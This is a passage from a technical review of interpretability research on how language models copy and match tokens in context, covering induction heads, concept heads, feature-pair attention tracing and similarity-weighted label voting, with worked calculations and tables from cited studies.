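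The comparison with MLP blocks is also hard to interpret because a block is much larger than a head, which is one of 8 to 16 in its layer. Setting a whole block to zero may simply disturb everything that follows. An MLP block could also help by preparing the vectors that the heads compare, which would make it part of the copying mechanism even though it copies nothing itself. MLP blocks have no such role in the two-layer circuit, because Elhage and colleagues found it in models without them.

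### When different circuits do the same thing

Larger models also have many more possible routes between components, so an automated search may find a different copying circuit each time it runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such differences mean that a model has several ways to copy. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, after which the model had to give the target. The words in each prompt were about equally common in the training data. They tested four frequency levels, plus a control in which common words appeared more often.

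The search method, ACDC, starts with every connection from one component's output to another component. It tests them one at a time, replacing the connection's signal with the signal from a prompt that has random words in place of the repeated ones. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the connection. Three runs for each of five conditions in each of five models gave 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits kept an average of 2.8% of about 80,600 connections.

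Circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. In Pythia-1.4B, however, most of the variation in which connections a circuit included came from the search itself. Two runs on the same condition had only 38.5% of their combined connections in common, so the 37% overlap between two circuits from different conditions is weak evidence that the model copies common and rare words differently.

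Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences had any function. They added the connections found at only one frequency level to the core shared by all conditions. These connections improved copying at the other levels 81% to 97% as much as at their original level. A somewhat larger core, shared by most conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Swapping internal states between frequency levels also showed that the states were interchangeable. Of the connections in the classic mechanism of previous-token heads and induction heads, 85% to 100% were shared by all conditions.

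A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the experimenters trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt; after another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations had already shown that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference.

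These results help explain why Niu and colleagues found, in tests on random tokens, that Pythia-12B copied rarer tokens less accurately. They make it more plausible that the model uses a single mechanism with poorer vectors for rare tokens, and less likely that it uses a separate, poorer mechanism. The two studies don't match exactly, because Bayat Makou and colleagues tested only whole lowercase words of similar length, and their four larger models copied at least 92.9% of them correctly at every frequency level. The drop in accuracy that Niu and colleagues found may have come largely from word fragments and other unusual tokens that Bayat Makou and colleagues left out.

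They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search had rejected. This made some circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were with only the connections the search had selected. A list of important heads can therefore seem to explain a behaviour that also depends on connections nobody has identified.

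Every prompt in the copying study called for an exact copy, so it is still unclear whether a model uses the same circuit for identical and similar matches. Researchers could help settle this with a version of the same transfer test, extracting one circuit from prompts with identical matches and another from prompts with similar matches, then running each circuit on the other kind of prompt.

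## Copying tokens and copying meanings in large models

Large models seem to have separate attention heads for copying tokens and for copying meanings. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for both in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Token induction heads, the familiar kind, copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads retrieve the meaning of a whole word or phrase, even when the tokenizer has split it into several tokens.

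The idea of two routes comes from research on reading. Psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that goes straight from a written word to its meaning. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could no longer work out how the words sounded, but he still had a rough idea of what they meant. Feucht and colleagues suspected that a model without its token induction heads would make similar mistakes.

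### Finding the two kinds of head

They used activation patching to find the heads. The clean prompt starts with random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w". The corrupted prompt has the same second half but different tokens before the line break, so it contains nothing useful to copy.

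The experimenters took one head's output at the last random token before the second "w" in the clean run and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted run. They then measured how much more likely the model was to continue "w" with "ax":

concept copying score = mean of [ P(c₂ | corrupted prompt with the patched head) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt) ]

Here c₂ is the second token of the word, and the mean is over 1,024 names and other entities. The token right after the patched position is "w", so a head that carried only the next token would barely raise the probability of "ax". For the token copying score, the experimenters replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

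Few heads scored highly on both measures. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. A head might also raise the probability of "ax" by copying a string of tokens without regard to meaning, so Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effects on random tokens were at most a third as large as those on real words.

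All these effects are small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times the effect of the next head. The effects are small partly because later heads have to carry the patched information forward one position before the model can use it. Their size makes it hard to be confident about the ranking below the first few heads.

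Attention patterns support the distinction between token heads and concept heads. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", where the model has first seen the whole word. Across all heads in this model, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept copying score correlated with attention to the last token of the word (0.44). Some heads show both patterns. One had the third-highest token copying score but also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may just copy the next "thing", whether token or concept.

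Both scores rely on exact matches, because the random tokens before the word are the same in both halves of the prompt. They measure what a head copies, but not whether the head would also match tokens that are only similar.

### Disabling one route at a time

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by mean ablation, using averages from ordinary documents, and tested the models on vocabulary lists. A prompt might list ten French words, followed by the English translations of the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. Other tasks required synonyms, antonyms or capitalised words, or an exact copy of English words or random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts. These were the results for Llama-2-7B.

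| Task | Concept induction heads disabled | Token induction heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |

This is stronger evidence for two routes than a drop on one task would be. Disabling token induction heads stops the model from copying random tokens, but it can still translate. Difficulty alone would not explain this, because if translation were simply harder than copying, disabling any important heads might harm translation first. The model can still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because it can copy them by token or by meaning. Disabling both kinds of head together would test this directly.

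The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in the other models. Llama-3-8B seemed to use a mixture of both for capitalisation. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling the concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling the token heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because Pythia had much less training than the others, which were each trained on at least 2 trillion tokens.

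The separation was also weaker for single-token words. When Llama-2-7B translated words from French, disabling the concept heads did less harm for single-token words than for words of two or three tokens. Token heads may be able to help with single-token words, since one token contains the whole word. This matters for few-shot prompts because many of their labels, such as "positive" or "yes", are short common words that may be single tokens.

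### Paraphrasing instead of copying

With 32 token induction heads disabled, about 3% of all its attention heads, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have copied word for word. Given a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". It also reordered some phrases but kept most of the meaning.

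When asked to copy a Python loop that selects every other item in a list, Llama-3-8B similarly wrote an equivalent one-line version. It was the only one of the four models whose rewritten code still did the same thing. Pythia-6.9B copied the *Pale Fire* sentence almost correctly with 16 heads disabled, but lost much of its meaning with 32. Feucht and colleagues chose these individual examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how often a model paraphrases accurately.

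The models also did worse at copying a whole vocabulary list than at supplying one missing word. Without the 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B wrote sentences containing words from the list, while OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B reproduced none of the words. Token induction heads may therefore help a model keep its place in a list or repeat its format, even when another mechanism can supply the words.

### A meaning that can appear in another language

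Concept induction heads seem to carry something that a model can express in more than one language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B two translation prompts with five demonstrations each. In one, the model had to translate the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and in the other, a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they inserted the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted outputs had changed the concept it expressed but not the language.

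The effect was strongest with about 80 heads and varied between language pairs. The result does not require a language-neutral representation, because a model could also translate an English-like representation into Chinese. Feucht and colleagues cite other research suggesting that models' internal concepts lean towards English on some tasks.

Concept heads could play two roles in the kitten prompt. A concept head might read the end of "Katze" and supply the meaning "cat", which would favour the wrong answer. Or it might read the query and supply the meaning "kitten", which the model could express as "Kätzchen" if other heads had identified the target language. Copying a meaning can therefore be a step in task inference. The vocabulary lists work in the second way, because the tenth French word is in the prompt and its English translation is not. The model can find the French word by an exact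 match, since "10." appears before both that word and the missing translation.

In earlier work from 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues extended the idea of induction beyond tokens by describing semantic induction heads, which encode how words relate in grammar and meaning. Feucht and colleagues instead define concept induction heads by their ability to copy words that span several tokens, so the two groups may not contain the same heads.

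### Do few-shot tasks need induction heads?

Vocabulary lists resemble few-shot prompts, but they don't ask the model to classify new inputs. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether induction heads matter for classification in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads on repeated random tokens, using only the attention part of the usual test for induction heads, and then disabled the top 1% or 3% by mean ablation. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

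In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, such as "fig panda", and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Crosbie and Shutova left out demonstrations too similar to the query, such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so that the model could not succeed just by copying from a near-identical pair. A harder version had four categories. The table shows accuracy with 3% of heads affected, after 20 demonstrations for the four-category task and ten for the others.

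| Model and task | Intact model | Induction heads disabled | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, two word categories | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, four word categories | 78.3% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
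| InternLM2-20B, two word categories | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, four word categories | 77.3% | 41.3% | 37.4% | 73.1% |

In Llama-3-8B, disabling 1% of the heads, about ten of 1,024, reduced accuracy to 59.7% on repeated letters but only to 96.2% on two word categories. Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

Disabling induction heads had similar effects on standard language tasks, measured by the improvement from giving the model ten demonstrations instead of none. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, disabling the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of that improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On the film-review dataset SST-2, disabling the same share of induction heads removed 113% of the improvement, so the model did worse with demonstrations than without them. The clearest exception was ETHOS,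 a hate-speech detection test, where disabling induction heads had no more effect than disabling random ones in this comparison.

These results may seem to conflict with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8B could still translate without its token induction heads. One difference is that a word's translation follows from its meaning, but nothing about "fig panda" suggests "Foo". The model has to get an arbitrary label from the prompt, and the token route is well suited to that. Induction heads may therefore be essential for retrieving labels and less important for tasks whose answers the model learned in training. This explanation fits the SUBJ and SST-2 results less well, because their labels were ordinary words. Alternatively, the ablations may also have disabled function vector heads, which encode the task.

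### Blocking only the induction pattern

Disabling a head removes everything it does, so Crosbie and Shutova also ran a test that blocked only the attention pattern that defines induction. At each token, they prevented the chosen heads from attending to tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of the same kind. In the word tasks, words from the same category also counted as the same kind, so at a fruit word, a head could not attend to an animal word that had directly followed another fruit word. In the letter tasks, the block covered only labels, line breaks and colons.

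In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention pattern did nearly as much damage as disabling the heads in most settings, and in InternLM2-20B it usually did more. A blocked head must still spread its attention over the remaining tokens, so it may add misleading information, whereas a disabled head adds only its average output. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend mainly on this pattern and use a fuzzy version of it.

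Each label comes right after a colon, and the model predicts its answer at the final colon. Blocking every token that followed a colon therefore prevents the chosen heads from reading any label from the answer position. This would disrupt both a head that picks the label of the most similar demonstration and one that combines information from all the labels. The experiment is good evidence that these heads need to read the labels, but weaker evidence about how they choose between "Foo" and "Bar".

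The attention patterns are some evidence of fuzzy matching. At the last token of "grape", the top induction head in Llama-3-8B attended to tokens that had followed other fruits, and Crosbie and Shutova saw similar behaviour in other heads and categories. They inspected only a few heads this way and acknowledge that their ablations can't show whether other mechanisms contribute.

### Choosing between several matches

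Different labels follow the earlier colons, so finding a colon is not enough to choose an answer, just as finding the arrow was not enough in the kitten prompt. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads choose when the same token has been followed by several different tokens.

They built sequences from chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders. For example, if the chunks are abc, bca and cba, the token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk but "b" in the third, so a head has to use the tokens before "c" as well. In the main experiments, each chunk had eight tokens, and four chunks appeared eight times each in random order. Harder sequences grouped the chunks themselves into larger repeating patterns.

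Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Saanum and colleagues found two kinds of induction head in these models. Static heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to all the successors of a token, regardless of context. As the sequence went on, adaptive heads in later layers learned to attend to successors in matching chunks. When they disabled all the induction heads, the two smaller models performed at chance and the largest became much worse, while disabling random heads had little effect.

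The adaptive heads depend on information about the surrounding chunk, which other heads seem to supply. To find those heads, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a head's output whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time for several heads, which the researchers call context matching heads. One of them, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attends to the previous token, like the first head in the classic induction circuit.

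With this one head disabled, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to select the ones from the right chunk. The previous-token head therefore carries more than the identity of one token. It can also pass on information that the previous position has already collected from further back, and several such heads in a row can build up a record of a longer context.

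This mechanism can work by exact matching alone. In these sequences, a head that compares the last few tokens with earlier strings of tokens will find the right successor without using the tokens' meanings. Saanum and colleagues also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 ambiguous sentences, each in two orders. In one, the writer mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then says they liked the Alamo, and the text ends with "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco".

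That example contains a literal clue, because "Alamo" appears twice. Others require background knowledge. One sentence mentions Stephen Hawking and Stephen King, says that the writer felt like reading fiction, and ends with "Stephen". Over the whole set, adaptive heads favoured the right continuation, while static heads did not. Some adaptive heads can apparently use information about meaning computed elsewhere in the model. But this part of the study measured only attention, so it doesn't show that the same circuit resolves the ambiguity in ordinary sentences. Saanum and colleagues doubt that context matching would be enough for puzzles that require abstract relationships between tokens.

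### Splitting an attention score into features

An attention pattern shows which positions a head attended to, but not why they matched. To find out, researchers can split the model's internal vectors into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as "a first name" or "the previous token was 'Aunt'". A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these features and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them.

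Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to explain attention scores. Let x_i be the vector at the position from which a head attends and x_j the vector at the position it might attend to. The dictionary gives approximate sums

x_i ≈ Σ_m a_m f_m and x_j ≈ Σ_n b_n f_n

where the f's are features and the a's and b's say how active they are. Multiplying out the score gives

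x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j ≈ Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n · f_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_n

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The full version also has terms for a constant bias and for the part of each vector that the dictionary doesn't capture. This is the same calculation that explains the two-layer induction circuit, but with learned features in place of a token and its tag.

Their main example of induction is a prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues could already trace the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but could not explain why the model attended to that word. The feature pairs suggested that the heads that copied "Sally" attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

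This match depends on an earlier step, in which other heads attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. In the small models, a previous-token head can do this by position alone. Here, the attention came mostly from a match between features for first names and features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by reducing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed these features only in the calculation of attention scores, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of the heads to get this effect. When they kept the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads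 normally compensate.

In this prompt, the head matches mainly on meaning, or at least on a category, and copies a specific name. A second prompt, which mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", shows both kinds of match at once. The model answers "Sue". One strong feature pair connects "Mary" with "the token after 'Mary'", as in literal induction. Another connects features for the names of aunts and uncles on both sides. The cross terms are weak, so the two matches contribute separately. The contributions might look like this, with made-up numbers:

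| Feature at the current position | Token after "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 2 |

The total score is 5.2. One head can therefore match on both token identity and meaning in the same calculation, so calling it either an exact or a fuzzy matcher would be misleading. Kamath and colleagues say that even using two pairs is a drastic simplification, because many other pairs contribute.

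Attention heads can also change a meaning as they move it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "petit" in French, a limited set of heads connects features for "small" with features for "large". Suppressing the features for "opposite" at the answer position made the model favour "petit" itself and French synonyms such as "faible". Because these heads turn a meaning into its opposite, neither token copying nor concept copying describes their behaviour well.

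### Loose matches and literal copies

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same model, reports that induction heads in early layers often copy after literal matches, while heads in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words across languages, and others match antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

One worked example is a head that matches rhymes. At "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The strongest feature pair connects the vowel sound at the end of the current line with "a line break after an 'ee' sound". The head matches loosely when choosing where to attend, but it copies the line break exactly, as a literal induction head would.

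This is the reverse of the vocabulary lists, where the model could find the word by matching its number exactly but had to copy a meaning rather than a token. Researchers call both cases "fuzzy."

Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, and it seemed to have a more general role on ordinary text. The head responds when the position it reads has features that mark content as relevant and the current position has features that show the model is about to produce such content. It then copies the relevant content. Similar feature pairs appeared in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification example and a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and do not yet have a description precise enough to test.

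### What feature tracing leaves unexplained

A position's share of attention depends on the scores of all positions, but feature pairs explain only one position's score at a time. If 15 other positions all score 0, the score of 5.2 for "Aunt Mary Sue" gives it 92% of the attention after the softmax. Without the literal pair, the score drops to 2.2 and the share to 38%, while without the pair about aunts and uncles, the score drops to 3.2 and the share to 62%. If there were no other positions, the share would be 100% in every case. Kamath and colleagues can compute feature pairs for every position, including pairs that reduce attention, but they still have to look for the important competitors by hand.

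This problem doesn't arise in the Sally prompt because it has only one plausible name. If the prompt also included "Uncle Bob", a head that matched names of aunts and uncles might attend to both. If it included two aunts, the head might need to weight the more recent one more heavily. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for future work.

The analysis also depends on the dictionary. The dictionary omits some of the information in the model's vectors, which prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model recognised the right answer to a multiple-choice question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists duplicated features and features that change between training runs among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. A match that appears to involve one feature for aunts' names in one dictionary might involve several in another.

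Other methods rely less on inspecting features one by one. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use an attention head's query and key weights to find the low-dimensional signals that cause it to attend to a token. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) still starts from learned features, but turns pairs of them into readable rules. Each rule makes an output feature more or less likely when a certain pattern appears in the input.

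A plausible rule for what a head does can be wrong about new cases. One head that Luger and colleagues studied connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Judging by its features, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986. In another example, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced that attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The word a head attends to may therefore have little to do with the information it matches or copies, which is a problem for any study that identifies fuzzy matching from attention patterns alone.

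## Matching a new input to labelled examples by similarity

A model could classify a new input by letting each demonstration vote for its own label and giving more weight to the demonstrations most like the query. Let x_q be the query, x_i the input of demonstration i, and y_i its label, written as a vector with a 1 for that label and a 0 for every other. The result of the vote is

ŷ = Σ_i K(x_q, x_i) y_i / Σ_i K(x_q, x_i)

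The kernel K gives each pair of inputs a positive weight that increases with their similarity. In statistics, averaging the labels with these weights is called kernel regression. An attention head computes the same kind of average over its value vectors. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that standard attention is kernel regression with the kernel exp(q·k / √d_k). A head whose value vectors hold labels could therefore carry out the whole vote.

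### Sharpness and tolerance

Let s_i be the similarity of demonstration i to the query, and let K = exp(β s_i), where β sets how strongly the vote favours more similar demonstrations. Suppose the prompt has one positive film review with similarity 2 to the query and two negative ones with similarities 1 and 0.

| Sharpness β | Weights of the three reviews | Share for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 33% |
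| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 67% |
| 5 | over 0.99, under 0.01, almost 0 | over 99% |

With a sharpness of 0, the model only counts labels and answers "negative". At 1, the nearest review outweighs the other two combined. At 5, the result is nearly the same as copying the nearest neighbour's label, the baseline that Bhattamishra and colleagues used for Boolean functions.

Sharpness is different from tolerance, which is how unlike the query a demonstration can be and still affect the answer. If all three similarities fall by 10, to −8, −9 and −10, the weights stay the same. Even a sharp vote can therefore copy from a poor match, as the induction circuit can. To ignore poor matches, a head needs another position to attend to. Suppose that a position without a label always scores 0. At sharpness 1, that position gets 8% of the attention with the original similarities and more than 99.9% with the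 lower ones.

### One step of gradient descent is also a vote

Some researchers describe in-context learning as a small training run inside the model. Suppose the thing being trained is a linear model that predicts w·x, with labels of +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Its least-squares loss on the demonstrations is

L(w) = ½ Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)²

and the gradient is −Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i) x_i. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives

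w₁ = η Σ_i y_i x_i

so the prediction for the query is

w₁·x_q = η Σ_i y_i ⟨x_i, x_q⟩

This is again a vote weighted by similarity, now measured by the dot product. With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the three reviews give η(2 − 1 − 0) = η, which is positive. The weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1, unlike those in kernel regression. An attention head without the softmax computes exactly this sum if its keys are the x_i, its values are the y_i and its query vector is x_q.

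Gradient descent differs more clearly from a vote at the second step:

w₂ = w₁ + η Σ_i (y_i − w₁·x_i) x_i

At each step of gradient descent, a demonstration counts in proportion to the error that remains on it. Duplicating a demonstration doubles its influence in the first step, but adds almost nothing over a long training run once the model fits that example. Evidence that a model weights demonstrations by similarity is therefore compatible with one step of gradient descent. To show that a model does more than take a similarity-weighted vote, researchers would need evidence that it corrects its errors on the demonstrations.

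*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the results behind the gradient-descent account. Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers trained on linear regression problems can emulate gradient descent and ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues found that such transformers approximate gradient descent and can learn to correct for the curvature of the loss. These results left open whether training would reliably find the necessary weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) addresses this question. In the setting it analyses, the best possible transformer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix Γ replaces the step size η. The prediction becomes Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ Γ x_q, which weights each example's label y_i by a learned measure of similarity between its input x_i and the new input x_q.

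Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that GPT models trained on ordinary text also perform gradient descent implicitly. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubted this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They pointed out that much of the supporting evidence came from models trained to learn in context, and that the weights theorists had constructed by hand had properties unlike those of real language models. They also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. The two responded differently to the order of the demonstrations, and the differences in their behaviour varied with the dataset, the model and the number of demonstrations.

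The effect of order is also a problem for kernel regression, since its formula, like the one for gradient descent, adds up the demonstrations, and a sum doesn't depend on order. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, raise another objection to the comparison with gradient descent: it is fragile when some labels are wrong, whereas in-context learning is robust. This objection applies to a long training run that fits every label, but not to a single step, in which the correct labels can outvote a few wrong ones. In-context learning isn't always robust either, as Wei and colleagues found when they exchanged the labels.

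### Where the votes are stored

If models vote, information about each demonstration's input has to reach its label, where a later head can weigh it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found early evidence for this in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They gave the models one demonstration per class on four classification datasets and blocked the label words from attending to any earlier text. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially. Blocking it in the last five layers had little effect, as did blocking it for random words instead of labels.

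In the later layers, the final position's attention to the label words predicted the model's answer with an area under the ROC curve of nearly 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. GPT2-XL also tended to confuse classes whose label positions had similar key vectors, as a similarity vote would. Wang and colleagues used four more examples per class to learn an extra weight for each label's attention, which raised average accuracy by 16.7% over ordinary prompting. This gain does not show that the original attention weights were well set.

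Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tested the vote more directly. They proved that, if text comes from a certain kind of hidden Markov model, ideal Bayesian inference from a prompt approaches kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows. Then, for each of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, they weighted each demonstration's label by the head's highest attention within that demonstration and calculated which label would win. On the SST-2 film reviews, the vote from the best head agreed with GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time and with the true label 86.4%.

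Much of that agreement would be expected even if the model's errors and the vote's were unrelated. GPT-J was right on 89.6% of these reviews and there were only two labels, so the two would agree about 79% of the time anyway. Picking the best of 448 heads raises the figure further. The best head for each of six datasets reproduced between 63% and 86% of the model's answers. Han and colleagues did not disable any heads in this test, so it doesn't show that GPT-J relies on a vote, only that a vote can reproduce GPT-J's answers fairly well.

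### The similarity that heads compute

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) disabled attention heads and used the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar". In a small example with GPT2-large, the prompt labelled "love" and "like" as "bar" and "eight" and "two" as "foo", and the model then had to label "one". When they translated one head's vectors into words, the value vectors at the labels corresponded to "Bar" or "foo". The key vector after "love" corresponded to words such as "kisses" and "happiness", and the one after "two" to "three", "twelve" and other numbers. The head therefore had information it could use to compare "one" with each earlier input and copy the matching label.

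Yu and Ananiadou therefore interpret a head's matrices W_Q and W_K, which determine where it attends, as a learned similarity measure. This measure plays the same role as the matrix Γ in preconditioned gradient descent. Two inputs can be far apart in the model's full vector space but close on the few features that these matrices select.

In Llama-7B and GPT-J, they identified 12 important heads, about 1% of the total in Llama, and report that intervening on them lowered average accuracy across five datasets from 87.6% to 24.4%. Six of the heads mainly support "foo" and six support "bar", and the average covers only cases where the disabled group supported the right answer. Disabling the "foo" heads in Llama reduced accuracy to almost zero when "foo" was right, but raised it from 89.0% to 99.2% when "bar" was right. The model had started to answer "bar" nearly every time, so its accuracy over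 both cases was about chance. This fits a vote in which one label loses its votes. The 24.4% figure isn't evidence that the model became worse than guessing.

### How much of the answer takes this route

Cho and colleagues combined these findings into a three-step circuit. The model first encodes each input at the token (such as a colon) just before its label. Attention heads then merge this encoding into the label token. Finally, heads at the end of the prompt find labels whose merged encodings resemble the query's encoding and copy those labels. The last two steps form an induction circuit that matches whole texts instead of single tokens.

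The experiments used six classification datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt. The table shows how blocking each connection in all layers changed the score of Llama 3 8B, which was 68.6% with no connections blocked. Blocking the same number of random connections lowered the score by less than two points in every case.

| Blocked connection | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| From each demonstration's text to the token before its label | −30.6 |
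| From the query's text to the final token | −28.4 |
| From the token before each label to the label | −3.4 |
| From the labels to the final token | −10.2 |
| None, but no demonstrations in the prompt | −17.9 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the circuit dominates. The encoding results support this conclusion, but any account would need the model to encode its inputs. Blocking the merging step, which is more specific to their account, had a small effect. Even when the final token could not read any label, the model still did better than with no demonstrations, so some of the demonstrations' benefit must come through other routes. For instance, the token before a label may hold a prediction of that label, which the final token can read directly.

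More than half of the heads that attended strongly to labels did not favour the right ones. Their output resembles a vote with a sharpness of 0, in which every example counts equally, and this would push the model towards the most common label in the prompt.

### Matching by class

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested separately what Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B match and what they copy, using short sentences with two arbitrary labels. They swapped the labels throughout a prompt, then patched internal states from the changed prompt into the original. In Qwen, value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect. When they kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, the key vectors carried most of the effect instead (2.35 of the 2.87 nats by which the answer moved). The label token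 therefore works like a memory entry whose key is the sentence's class and whose value is the label.

In their control experiment, replacing a demonstration's sentence with a different one of the same class moved the answer by only 0.08 nats. If the vote depended on the overall similarity of sentences, the change should have been larger, because some replacements should have been much closer to the query than others. On these prompts, the model seems to treat all complaints as about equally similar, which is hard to distinguish from following a rule that assigns "bar" to complaints. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues found that a nearly identical review influenced the answer unusually strongly, although their prompts contained much closer matches.

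The comparison also relies on the heads' weights to translate between the query and the demonstrations, which represent class along different directions. In Qwen, two heads carried 40% of the effect of changing the query's class. Their output had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the direction that marks class at the labels, but it aligned with the directions to which the label-reading heads respond.

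The model can only match on features that it computes. More demonstrations can make a vote more reliable, but they can't supply a missing feature. Some distinctions, such as the third letter of a word, never influenced the labels, however many demonstrations the prompt had. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the label tokens by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

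### When the head ignores every label

Attention in these models also depends on a position that competes with the labels. Let n be the number of matching labels out of N, and let L be their score, with non-matching labels at 0. Gao and Gao describe the share of a head's attention that goes to matching labels as

m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

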